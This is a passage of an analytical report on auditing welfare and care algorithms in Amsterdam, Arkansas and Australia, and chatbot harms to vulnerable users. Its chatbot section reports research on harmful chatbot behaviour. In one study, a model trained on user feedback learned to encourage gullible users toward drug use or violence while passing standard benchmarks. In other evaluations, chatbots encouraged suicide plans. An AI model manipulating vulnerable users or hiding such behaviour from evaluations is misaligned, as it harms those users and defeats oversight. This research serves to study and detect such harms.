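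In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. Groot Wassink said he stopped it because the city could not rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do so, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to reduce it. She is right that the standard was impossible to meet, and the city's caseworkers did not meet it either.

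### What the Participation Council objected to

In late 2021, long before the pilot, city officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, two months before the city's analysts found bias in the first model, the council called for an end to the experiment. It objected to variables it considered discriminatory, such as year of birth, and to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also argued that processing everyone's personal data to find fraud was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

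The city removed age and some other variables, which addressed the objection it could act on by changing the model, and then went ahead. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed because the group had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. But Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, described a fairly practical question: "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" An auditor could try to answer that question, but not by comparing groups.

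A parity metric is most useful for the complaint about age. An auditor can compare error rates for people under and over 30, for example, and Lighthouse obtained the counts needed to do this. But equal rates would not satisfy someone who thinks it wrong to treat a person's age as grounds for suspicion.

Proportionality is much harder to capture with a parity metric. If 3% of the pilot's 1,582 applications were fraudulent, about 47 people were committing fraud. Even if the model caught them all, some 360 of its 408 flags would have gone to people who were not. Many of these people may have made honest mistakes, and the city counted such flags as correct if the mistake deserved investigation. The model could have flagged the same number of people under perfect parity. Publishing each group's rates alongside the gap would help, but the council objected to the screening of everyone else as well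 as to wrongful flags, and a confusion matrix counts a person the model screened and cleared as a success.

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist, reviewed fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and reached a similar conclusion. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she found that the methods can measure a difference between groups but cannot show whether it is justified or how it affects the people it disadvantages.

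A vulnerability-weighted audit could reflect more of the council's case, but only if the auditor counted more people. The total H from the previous section covers people with wrongful cuts, so the same measure applied to Smart Check would cover only wrongly flagged applicants. The auditor would have to add the burden on people whom the city investigated with good reason, and perhaps a small burden for everyone whose data it processed.

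Weights would also work differently here than they did for Ruth and Daniel. Almost everyone who applies for welfare depends on the city for money, so a weight for dependence would hardly distinguish one applicant from another. The weight matters when the auditor compares harm to applicants with savings to the city, which projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year. The more heavily the auditor weights a wrongful investigation, the more the city would need to save to justify it.

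That calculation would not automatically favour the Participation Council. The city also projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection by catching mistakes before the city paid out money it would later reclaim. Those people depend on welfare too, so a weight that magnifies the harm of a wrongful investigation should also magnify the benefit of avoiding a debt.

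Applicants differ in how long they can wait for a payment, and those without savings may have to borrow to buy groceries during an investigation. The city already had data on applicants' assets, which were among the model's 15 features. It could have published wrongful flags separately for applicants with and without savings, and for those with and without children. It could also have adopted a harm floor under which no applicant without savings goes unpaid during an investigation.

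Neither kind of audit could have met the demand for democratic control. City councillors learned about the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. De Zwart questioned the whole project's purpose and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Such a model might use much of the same data, but its errors would be far less frightening for the people it flagged.

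### Back to the caseworkers

The city had also run its parity test on its own caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women and Dutch applicants also fared worse in the pilot.

When the city cancelled Smart Check, applicants went back to this process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the cancellation "a decision to go back to the analog process" and said that process had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, complained that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

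Van der Vliet was not surprised to hear that the existing system discriminated, and said the council had always maintained this. But welfare recipients could not have learned how large the gap was from experience alone, or from an audit that weighted harms by dependence and ignored demographic groups. Such an audit might also have missed the first model's bias against people with non-Western nationalities, which was much larger than the gap between men and women in the pilot.

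There are still reasons to prefer a biased caseworker to a biased model. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls", leaving people with mistakes that were harder to correct. His concern is another example of moral distance, though the city did keep several employees between the model and the final decision. On the evidence the city had, proportionality was a better reason to cancel than bias. The pilot could not rule out bias in the model, but it did not show that the old process was fairer either. If the model was going to flag a quarter of applicants to find a small amount of fraud, however, the council had a strong objection whichever groups those applicants came from.

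### How far one case goes

This one case shows that a careful parity audit can miss a group the auditors didn't think to test, and that a model can look fair on old applications and then fall short on new ones. It doesn't show how often either happens. Amsterdam is also unusual because it tested more than Rotterdam did and disclosed its work immediately, whereas Lighthouse had spent over a year trying to get similar material elsewhere.

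The figures need some caution because the city ran the tests itself. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. However, the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, and its new results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain.

The case also cannot show that a vulnerability-weighted audit would have done better, because nobody carried one out. The parity figures record who was flagged, but not how long people waited for their money or what they went without in the meantime. An auditor would have had to ask the 408 applicants about both.

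## Formulas that set disabled people's care in Arkansas and Australia

Amsterdam's figures left out what welfare applicants went without during an investigation. In Arkansas, a formula began setting disabled people's weekly hours of home care in 2016, and lawyers collected some evidence of what those people went without.

### Twenty-three groups with fixed hours

ARChoices is an Arkansas programme within Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. It pays aides to help about 8,800 older and disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing, so that they can stay out of nursing homes. *ARChoices*, a client handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued the state over the programme, describes how the state decided each person's hours of care. Until 2013, a nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and chose the number of hours. From 2013, nurses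 asked more than 280 questions but still chose the hours. In January 2016, the state merged two older programmes into ARChoices and ended the nurses' discretion. Software now used each person's diagnoses and answers to place them in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours.

The algorithm applied 16 pages of rules written by people and did not use machine learning. In principle, anyone with the rules could have worked out a client's group by hand, but according to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. During a federal trial, the department's software and the founder of the grouping system produced different results for the same client. The department also admitted in court documents that it had lost the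 data on which it had based each group's hours.

Arkansas had reason to want a formula, because two nurses can easily disagree about how much help a person needs, and the less persuasive client may lose out. The state's Department of Human Services also says the federal agency overseeing Medicaid approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with "an objective tool".

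### Who lost hours

Of the people the state had assessed by May 2016, 47% lost hours, 43% gained hours and 10% saw no change, according to *Judge*, a May 2018 newspaper report by Davis. The newspaper took all three figures from Legal Aid, a party to the case, though the 47% comes from a state review. Legal Aid's estimate that about 4,000 people lost hours appears to apply the 47% to the whole programme, including people the state had not yet reassessed.

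These percentages don't show how much anyone gained or lost, and Legal Aid of Arkansas says the department released no data on this. Its handout gives a hypothetical example in which the gains average two hours a week and the losses six. Recipients would then lose about two hours a week on average (0.47 × 6 − 0.43 × 2 = 1.96), although almost as many people gained as lost.

About 100 people came to Legal Aid in one year. Most had been receiving at least 40 hours of care a week and had lost between 20% and 60% of those hours. Legal Aid concluded that the formula had hurt the most severely limited people most. Its clients are a poor sample for estimating the typical cut, because people who lose a lot have more reason to call a lawyer.

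The limits on hours better support Legal Aid's conclusion. Before 2016, older recipients could get up to about 48 hours a week and younger disabled people up to 56. Davis reports from Legal Aid's figures that by November 2016, one person had qualified for the new maximum of 81 hours and 158 people for 46. Everyone else the state had assessed received 37 or fewer. The higher allotments went to people who met special criteria, such as relying on a breathing machine. Someone who went from 56 hours to 37 or fewer would have lost at least 19 hours a week, or 34%.

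### Rulings about notice

In the first important ruling, in October 2016, a federal judge found that the state had not given a 90-year-old recipient enough information about why it was cutting her hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Seven recipients then sued in state court in January 2017, arguing that the department had not given the public enough detail about the formula before adopting it. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen agreed and barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule.

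The department tried to get around this with an emergency rule, which did not require public notice. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt of court (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*).

These rulings concerned what the state had to tell its clients and the public. None depended on unequal treatment of demographic groups or on whether the hours were enough. Griffen's order left the department free to use the same formula once it had followed the correct procedure.

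The department said stopping the formula left it unable to enrol new people or carry out regular reassessments. Kevin De Liban, Legal Aid's lawyer, replied that nurses could go back to deciding the hours, but the department argued that its federal approval required the formula.

The state introduced a different assessment system in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, describes it as less complex but still algorithmic. The new system classed 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they had a chance to appeal. That figure doesn't show how many still needed help, but for anyone who did, losing every hour was worse than a cut to 37 hours. Their lawyers sued individual state officials. The state eventually settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix the appeals process, explain cuts better and keep key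 statistics.

### What equal cuts would have hidden

An auditor checking the 2016 formula for parity would have compared how often Black and white recipients lost hours, and how often women and men did. These comparisons were reasonable, since the rules might have given too few hours for a condition more common in one group. Outsiders couldn't make them because, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the department released no data on who had gained or lost hours. To compare false positive rates, an auditor would also have needed someone to reassess the clients.

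If an auditor had done all this and found that 47% of every group had lost hours, with the same false positive rate in each, the formula would have passed whether each wrongful cut was two hours a week or twenty. The auditor could account for the size of the cuts by publishing the average loss in each group. She might then have found a disparity by age, since younger disabled people had started with a higher limit and could lose more hours.

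Average losses don't show what people used the hours for. Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia, lost nine of her 33 weekly hours of care under the assessment that replaced the 2016 formula. Her lawsuit, which the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quotes, alleged that she had to skip about one meal a day, lie in urine-soaked pads for several hours longer, shower only every other day and stop leaving the house. It also alleged that her skin problems had worsened. These are allegations, but an auditor could check them by visiting her.

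### What a care-based audit would record

Legal Aid of Arkansas advised clients to log any extra help from family or friends, how long it took, and what they still could not do. It also told them to record falls and hospital trips. The log was meant for appeals, but an auditor could use much the same form.

| Item | What the auditor would record | What a count of cuts misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks left undone | Missed meals, washing, toileting and outings, along with falls and hospital visits | Nine lost hours could mean a dusty house or a missed meal every day |
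| Alternatives | Who else can help, how often, and whether the client can afford to pay someone | Ruth has a daughter nearby, while Daniel has nobody |
| Effects on unpaid carers | Extra hours of care, lost sleep, paid work given up, and the carer's own health | A relative's work can make a cut look harmless |
| Time to correction | Days from the cut until the client gets the hours back | An error that lasts three days counts the same as one that lasts three months |

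The auditor could keep the first three items consistent by accounting for every hour of care a client needed and lost. Either the task goes undone, a relative does it unpaid, or the client pays someone. Ruth and Daniel each lost 28 hours a week. If Ruth's daughter covers 24 of them, the audit should record 24 hours of unpaid care and four hours of undone tasks. For Daniel, it should record 28 hours of undone tasks. This avoids counting the same bath twice, as a harm to Ruth and as work for her daughter.

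Counting hours doesn't show everything a carer loses. Ruth's daughter might spend a free afternoon with her mother, or she might give up a paid shift to be there. On Kittay's view of carers, the daughter's losses matter as well as Ruth's. The auditor should therefore interview carers separately, since a client may not know what a relative has given up or may not want to say.

Time to correction depends partly on how appeals work. Arkansas recipients who appealed within ten days were supposed to keep their hours until the hearing, but they would owe the state for the extra care if they lost. A cautious recipient might accept a wrongful cut to avoid risking that debt. Dearmore appealed two weeks before her cut took effect and asked to keep her hours, but the state cut them anyway. She sued 12 weeks later, alleging that for more than a year and a half the department had assigned nobody to check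 whether people had appealed in time to keep their benefits. At least six others whose benefits the state had stopped or reduced during an appeal got them back only after a Legal Aid lawyer contacted the department. An auditor should therefore report correction times separately for people with and without a lawyer.

Such an audit would be slower than a parity audit and would rely on people's own accounts, sometimes from clients who were appealing for more hours. Visiting a random sample would reduce both problems. The audit would also need to cover the 43% whose hours rose. Some of them may have been missing meals when nurses set their hours, and auditors who interviewed only people whose hours were cut would not find out that the formula had helped them.

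### Australia's assessment and budget method

Australia is about to make a similar change on a much larger scale. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for about 800,000 people. They have largely relied on health professionals' reports to request funding, but interviews of one to three hours with agency staff will increasingly replace these reports, according to SBS. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, sets out the plan:

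1. An assessor records how often a participant needs support, and how much, in 12 areas of life such as mobility and self-care. This part is a modified version of I-CAN, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs.
2. A questionnaire covers the participant's circumstances, including living arrangements and unpaid help from family and friends.
3. Some participants also have one or more of 23 targeted assessments, for example for epilepsy or home modifications.
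4. Rules translate the results into the types of support that the participant needs.
5. The budget method turns those needs into money, using 18 categories of support.

The calculation differs by category. A complex home modification needs a quote, behaviour support has set funding levels, and help at home depends on the estimated hours and their price. People in remote areas get an adjustment. For support in the community, the department proposes a default amount instead of one chosen by an official. As officials describe it, the procedure is again rule-based, though more detailed than sorting everyone into 23 groups. The NDIS's *a new way of planning* promises that trained staff will always approve the plans.

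Adults will begin moving to the new system in April 2027, and the department expects all participants to have moved by December 2030. The government had planned to start in mid-2026 but delayed to allow more consultation and testing, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS rules public consultation on new framework planning*. The August paper promised details of the budget calculations later in 2026, and the department says the rules will set them out in full. If so, participants should be able to check how the agency reached their budgets, which even senior officials in Arkansas could not do.

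### Consistency and validation

The Australian government wants people with similar needs to receive similar budgets. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026) argues that the current approach produces inconsistent decisions and more disputes, and can be difficult, costly and slow. The NDIS also expects the new approach to reduce the need for expensive reports.

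The argument for consistency is good, because a scheme is unfair if one participant gets more help than another with the same needs because she could pay for a better report. But consistency only concerns how budgets compare with each other. Arkansas gave everyone in a group the same hours, which could have been too few for all of them.

It is also unclear how well the Australian assessment works. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS rules* (2026) calls the methodology "independently validated" but also describes testing and validation as ongoing. Both statements could be true if the first refers to the original I-CAN, which has been in use for over 20 years, and the second to the agency's modified version. But the Centre for Disability Studies, which developed I-CAN, warns in its *I CAN v6 Support Needs Assessments FAQs* (2025) that an I-CAN assessment "is not the same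 as" the NDIS assessment, so evidence for the original is not enough to establish how well the NDIS version works.

Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, objected in March that nobody had yet tested the assessment's validity with autistic people. In a submission to the Australian Senate, a researcher argued more broadly that the tool lacked proper validation and independent review (reported in Weisenberger, 2026, *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*). The department could answer these critics by publishing its test results, including separate results for autistic participants.

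A valid assessment can still lead to a bad budget. Arkansas's nurses may have recorded their clients' needs accurately, but the state could no longer produce the data used to set each group's hours of care. The Australian agency is running mock assessments with participants, partly to find out whether the resulting budgets are appropriate. Testing the budgets matters as much as validating the assessment questions.

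### Challenging a budget

A participant who is unhappy with the assessment can raise it with an agency official, who may arrange another. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, she can also ask for an internal review of the decision approving the supports in her plan, and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The department's summary, *The new framework planning process*, says that reviews focus on the assessment and the budget method.

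The reviews must also follow the NDIS rules, which will contain the budget method. A participant could therefore argue that the assessor misunderstood her needs or that the agency misapplied the method. She would probably find it much harder to argue that the method itself gives people like her too little. Someone other than the tribunal will have to check whether correctly calculated budgets are adequate, and an audit could do that.

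Some participants are already losing funding for a different reason. NDIS's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) announced reductions over 12 months in funding for social, economic and community participation and for improving daily living skills. Help with eating, dressing and toileting is exempt. Participants cannot seek a review of the reduction itself, though those who need 24-hour support and have large budgets can ask for a change to their plans.

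The agency attributes these reductions to the new NDIS laws and does not link them to I-CAN or the budget method, which won't apply until April 2027. But the two changes share a legal background. Gilbert + Tobin's *NDIS in motion June 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the bill Parliament passed in August, says one part of the bill enables the budget method rules. An auditor measuring the new method's effect should compare budgets with those from before October 2026 and with those from just before the switch. Otherwise a participant whose budget fell in October and then stayed level would seem to have lost nothing.

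### Family help as a deduction

The consultation paper includes an "informal supports offset" for support at home and in the community. The offset adjusts for how often unpaid help is available and how durable that help is, but the paper doesn't give its size. Suppose an Australian assessor found that Ruth needed 40 hours a week and the method deducted 28 for her daughter's help. Ruth's budget would cover 12 hours. An auditor who checked only whether the agency had applied the rules would find no error.

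A reasonable case for such a deduction is that it leaves more of a limited budget for people like Daniel, but the saving comes from the daughter's unpaid work. During the consultation, people asked the government not to replace funded support with informal care. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing replied that it would monitor the effects on unpaid carers, including women.

Carers Australia (2026) wants the agency to include carers explicitly in assessments, planning and reviews. That would help with the offset, because Ruth may not know that her daughter is thinking of going back to work. An assessor who asked only Ruth could record her daughter's help as lasting when it was about to end.

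If the daughter stopped helping, Ruth could ask for a new assessment, since a significant and lasting change in unpaid help is one of the accepted grounds. Under changes that took effect in August, the agency has 90 days to decide whether to reassess a plan (NDIS, 2026). Participants can also request urgent funding in a crisis, so Ruth might not have to wait that long. An auditor should measure how long people in her position actually wait. The agency's questionnaire will record who has unpaid help, so the agency could publish budgets and waiting times separately for participants with and without such help.

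## Experiments on chatbots with users of differing vulnerability

An auditor cannot repeat the cut to Daniel's hours on someone else to compare the harm, but researchers can save a chatbot's answer and assess how risky it would be for different people. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) did this for health and financial advice. It compared context-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator sees only the question and the answer, with context-aware evaluation, in which the evaluator also sees a description of the person asking.

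### One answer, rated for different people

The test used 48 questions, six on each of eight themes, including debt, home ownership, dieting and substance use. The researchers had a language model write candidate questions from Reddit posts and picked the final set themselves. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, none of which contained personal details.

People with postgraduate degrees and self-reported professional experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile listed 14 facts, including income, debt, health and family situation. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made one another worse, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. The researchers kept three profiles at each level for each theme, 72 in all.

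Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, acted as the judge. It scored the likelihood of harm, the severity of harm and the adequacy of any warnings, and then gave an overall safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). These are the average overall scores:

| Advice and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
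| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge had the user's profile. Without a profile, the judge rated each answer as if the user's vulnerability were between low and medium.

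One of the invented clients, Aisha, is 17 and has recently regained weight after anorexia. The chatbot was asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. It recommended eating fewer calories than she burns, weighing herself once or twice a week and measuring her waist, and mentioned disordered eating only in the last line. This advice is reasonable for many adults, but it could trigger a relapse in someone like Aisha.

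The other published example is less convincing. James does gig work for $18,000 a year, has $3,500 of credit card debt and no savings, and wants to know what to do with a small inheritance. The chatbot told him to put the money in a savings account while he decided. Kempermann and colleagues call this damaging because the card charges over 20% interest and the account pays about 4%. That difference comes to about $47 a month on $3,500, and the chatbot's next step was to pay off high-interest debt. They also worry, plausibly, that terms such as "CD ladders" would confuse him and make him put off the decision. But a relapse into anorexia can be fatal, and both answers scored 2 or 3, so the scores seem too coarse to show how much worse one harm is than another.

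### A point built into the instructions

Part of the two-point drop may come from the judge's instructions. Unlike the context-blind version, the context-aware version allowed the judge to give a score one point lower than the scoring rules otherwise implied for highly vulnerable users, and one point higher for users with low vulnerability.

Across the six rows of the table, the drop for highly vulnerable users ranges from 1.8 to 2.2 points. If the judge always used the one-point allowance, only 0.8 to 1.2 points would remain. The rise for users with low vulnerability is at most 0.8 points, so it could come entirely from the allowance. The instructions also told the judge to consider the user's circumstances when scoring likelihood and warnings, so the extra point counts vulnerability twice.

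Nobody checked the judge's ratings against those of human experts, which Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge as a fundamental limitation. They take some reassurance from the similar results for all three models, but the same judge rated all three, and a biased judge would also be consistent. The clients were hypothetical, nobody followed the advice, and developers have since replaced the models. The direction of the result is believable, particularly in cases like Aisha's, but the estimate of its size is not reliable.

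### Telling the chatbot more

Real users might mention relevant facts such as anorexia, so in a second study Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from each profile to the question and collected new answers. They chose the facts using two rankings for each theme. Ten professionals ranked the 14 facts by their importance for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health themes and 3.75 for finance themes.

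The extra facts helped highly vulnerable users most, raising their scores from about 3 to almost 4. With five facts, the gap between context-blind and context-aware scores for financial advice narrowed from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9. For health advice, the gap was still 1.3–1.4 points.

The gap probably remained partly because a message with five facts leaves out nine others. On investing, both lists included income, savings, debt and age, so James's message would have covered his credit card but not his difficulty with complicated financial products. It is also hard to know in advance which facts a chatbot needs. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the professionals' rankings of the facts scored 0.84 for debt advice but only 0.15 for substance use.

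The gap may also remain because of how the judge allowed for vulnerability. If it took a point off for high vulnerability however well an answer suited the user, disclosure could not close the gap. The remaining gap in finance is smaller than that one point, so disclosing five facts may have narrowed it nearly as far as disclosure could. The health result is better evidence that a chatbot can know the main facts about someone and still give risky advice.

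Even these results may overstate how much people disclose, because participants reported what they would tell a chatbot, which may differ from what they actually type. The study also covered only single questions, but a chatbot can learn more over a long conversation or from its memory of earlier ones.

### Harm aimed at two users in a hundred

In their first study, Kempermann and colleagues kept the answer the same and varied the user. But a chatbot may give worse answers to people who are easier to harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training could cause this. They trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users.

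In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users tempted by things like drug use or violence. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The background text for this 2% suggested that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged these users to give in and behaved normally with everyone else. It learned to tell them apart from other users even when the text did not describe them as gullible.

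Suppose such a chatbot has 10,000 users and gives harmful advice to all 200 who are easily swayed and to none of the other 9,800. Its average rate of harmful advice is 2%, the same as if it had given harmful advice to 200 users at random. If easily swayed people are equally common among men and women, the rate is 2% for each sex, so the chatbot passes a parity audit that compares them. Reporting results separately for easily swayed users and everyone else would show rates of 100% and 0%, but only if the auditor knew which users were easily swayed.

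Williams and colleagues found that standard tests also missed the harmful behaviour. On benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as before training. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the behaviour in the therapy setting. To detect it, an auditor would have had to test the model with conversations like those it was trained on.

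This early work demonstrated a mechanism but did not measure how often it occurs. The researchers chose the 2% figure themselves, and no real person took part. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later used automated analysis to look for related patterns in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. Conversations involving vulnerability tended to have more potential for this and similar harms.

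In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the ones with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on such ratings could therefore reward harmful answers, as it did in the earlier simulation. But this study was observational, and two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. It doesn't show that Claude had learned to single out vulnerable people, and it mostly measured the potential for harm rather than what happened to users afterwards.

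### Trials of emotional dependence

Two large randomised trials with real people examined emotional dependence, which roughly means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it. This differs from dependence in Daniel's sense, because someone with many close friends can still become attached to a chatbot.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, people using the engaging voice finished 0.11 points lower than those using text, and people using the neutral voice finished 0.07 points lower.

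These differences are tiny, and they come from an analysis that adjusts for the time people spent with the chatbot. Participants spent longer with the voice versions, so time was partly a result of the treatment, and adjusting for it weakens the randomised comparison. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

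The trial offers only hints about who is most at risk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the preregistered questions, which concerned types of voice and conversation, not types of user. In exploratory analyses, people who had used companion chatbots before finished 0.12 points higher on dependence. Among participants who started with high dependence, those given the engaging voice ended up less dependent than those using text, contrary to the natural guess that a warmer chatbot is worst for people who are already attached.

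In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's warmth more directly, by adjusting the internal activity of a Llama model. They made five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to befriend the user. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

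The relationship-seeking versions raised distress at the end of conversations by 6.04 points on a 100-point scale, and the desire for future AI companionship by 5.83 points, compared with the colder versions. They had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The moderately friendly version produced the most attachment, and the friendliest produced less.

An average rise of six points could mean a small change in everyone or a large change in a few people, so Kirk and colleagues also tracked individuals. They found that 23% of participants became more distressed at parting while liking the chatbot less. They treat this pattern as a sign of dependency, though it isn't a diagnosis. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a colder one, one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, as they often are with companion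 apps, one more person showed it for every 11.

Neither trial set out to recruit vulnerable people. Kirk and colleagues sampled the general population and warn that the danger may be greater for vulnerable users. The effects on users' friends and family also remain largely unknown. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) used care ethics to study these effects, interviewing 17 young Americans who had mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. One concern in the interviews was that a chatbot might discourage the give and take of friendship. A trial could test this by also surveying participants' friends.

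### Evaluations that vary the simulated user

Exposing people with psychosis to a chatbot to see whether it makes them worse would be unethical, so researchers simulate such users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots. An AI model played users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment (a strong fear of abandonment). Each user had one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. Another model rated from 1 to 10 how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was.

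The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. The published test statistics imply that the type of vulnerability explains about 44% of the variation in scores that the study's other factors don't explain. Simulated healthy adults with the same six aims got significantly less concerning replies. Products also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, GPT-5 averaged 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Except for Grok, newer versions generally did better than older ones, which is another reason not to apply Kempermann and colleagues' scores to current models.

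Unlike Kempermann and colleagues, this team checked its judge against clinicians. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the correlation between judge and clinician was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same reply. The judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was not very strong. The team also instructed the simulated users to draw out bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

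*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot products as the public uses them. Researchers at Singapore's media regulator and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, simulated 960 conversations between the chatbots and users in a suicidal crisis. The six simulated users included teenagers, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow. In each conversation, the user had either suicidal thoughts or a suicide plan. An AI judge counted the chatbots' harmful behaviours, such as encouraging the plan or discouraging contact with other people.

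| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0% to 92.5% |

These averages combine opposite trends. When the user had a suicide plan, not just suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, but recognising it did not ensure a safe reply. In Tronto's terms, Grok was often attentive but not competent.

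Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but did not check the judge's ratings. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which could have favoured GPT-5.5. Every simulated user was in crisis, so Liao and colleagues can compare products and stages of a crisis but cannot show how much worse the products behave with vulnerable people than with others. Weilnhammer and colleagues address that question better because their study included healthy controls. Neither evaluation settles whether auditors should sort real users into vulnerable groups at all, a practice that critics such as Fineman reject.

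### From a score to a weight

Aisha's example shows that the same answer can be fairly safe for one person and dangerous for another. The simulations show that some chatbots also give worse answers to more vulnerable people. An auditor who tests a chatbot only for an average user can miss both problems.

The drop from 5 to 3 does not justify a vulnerability weight of 5/3, because the numbers on the scale are only labels. If the scale had run from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same drop would have been from 4 to 2, which gives a weight of two. In the earlier choice between home-care systems X and Y, a weight of 5/3 produces a tie and a weight of two favours X, so the auditor's recommendation would depend on how the scale was numbered.

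*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) takes a more careful approach in a trial benchmark for American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. It combines each chatbot's failure rate with estimates of how many teenagers ask, how common each problem is and how severe it is. The failure rates come from test conversations, and even these are uncertain because the AI evaluator agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled items. The severity figures have to come from other sources, so the benchmark reports how its results change when those figures change.

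Better trials could supply more of these figures. Suppose one found that a friendly chatbot made one in 23 people dependent in the general population, but one in five among people who were already lonely. An auditor would then know that lonely people faced more than four times the general risk, and follow-up interviews could show how badly each person was affected. Even with more participants, she would still have to decide whether the same harm should count for more when it happens to someone with nobody else to turn to.

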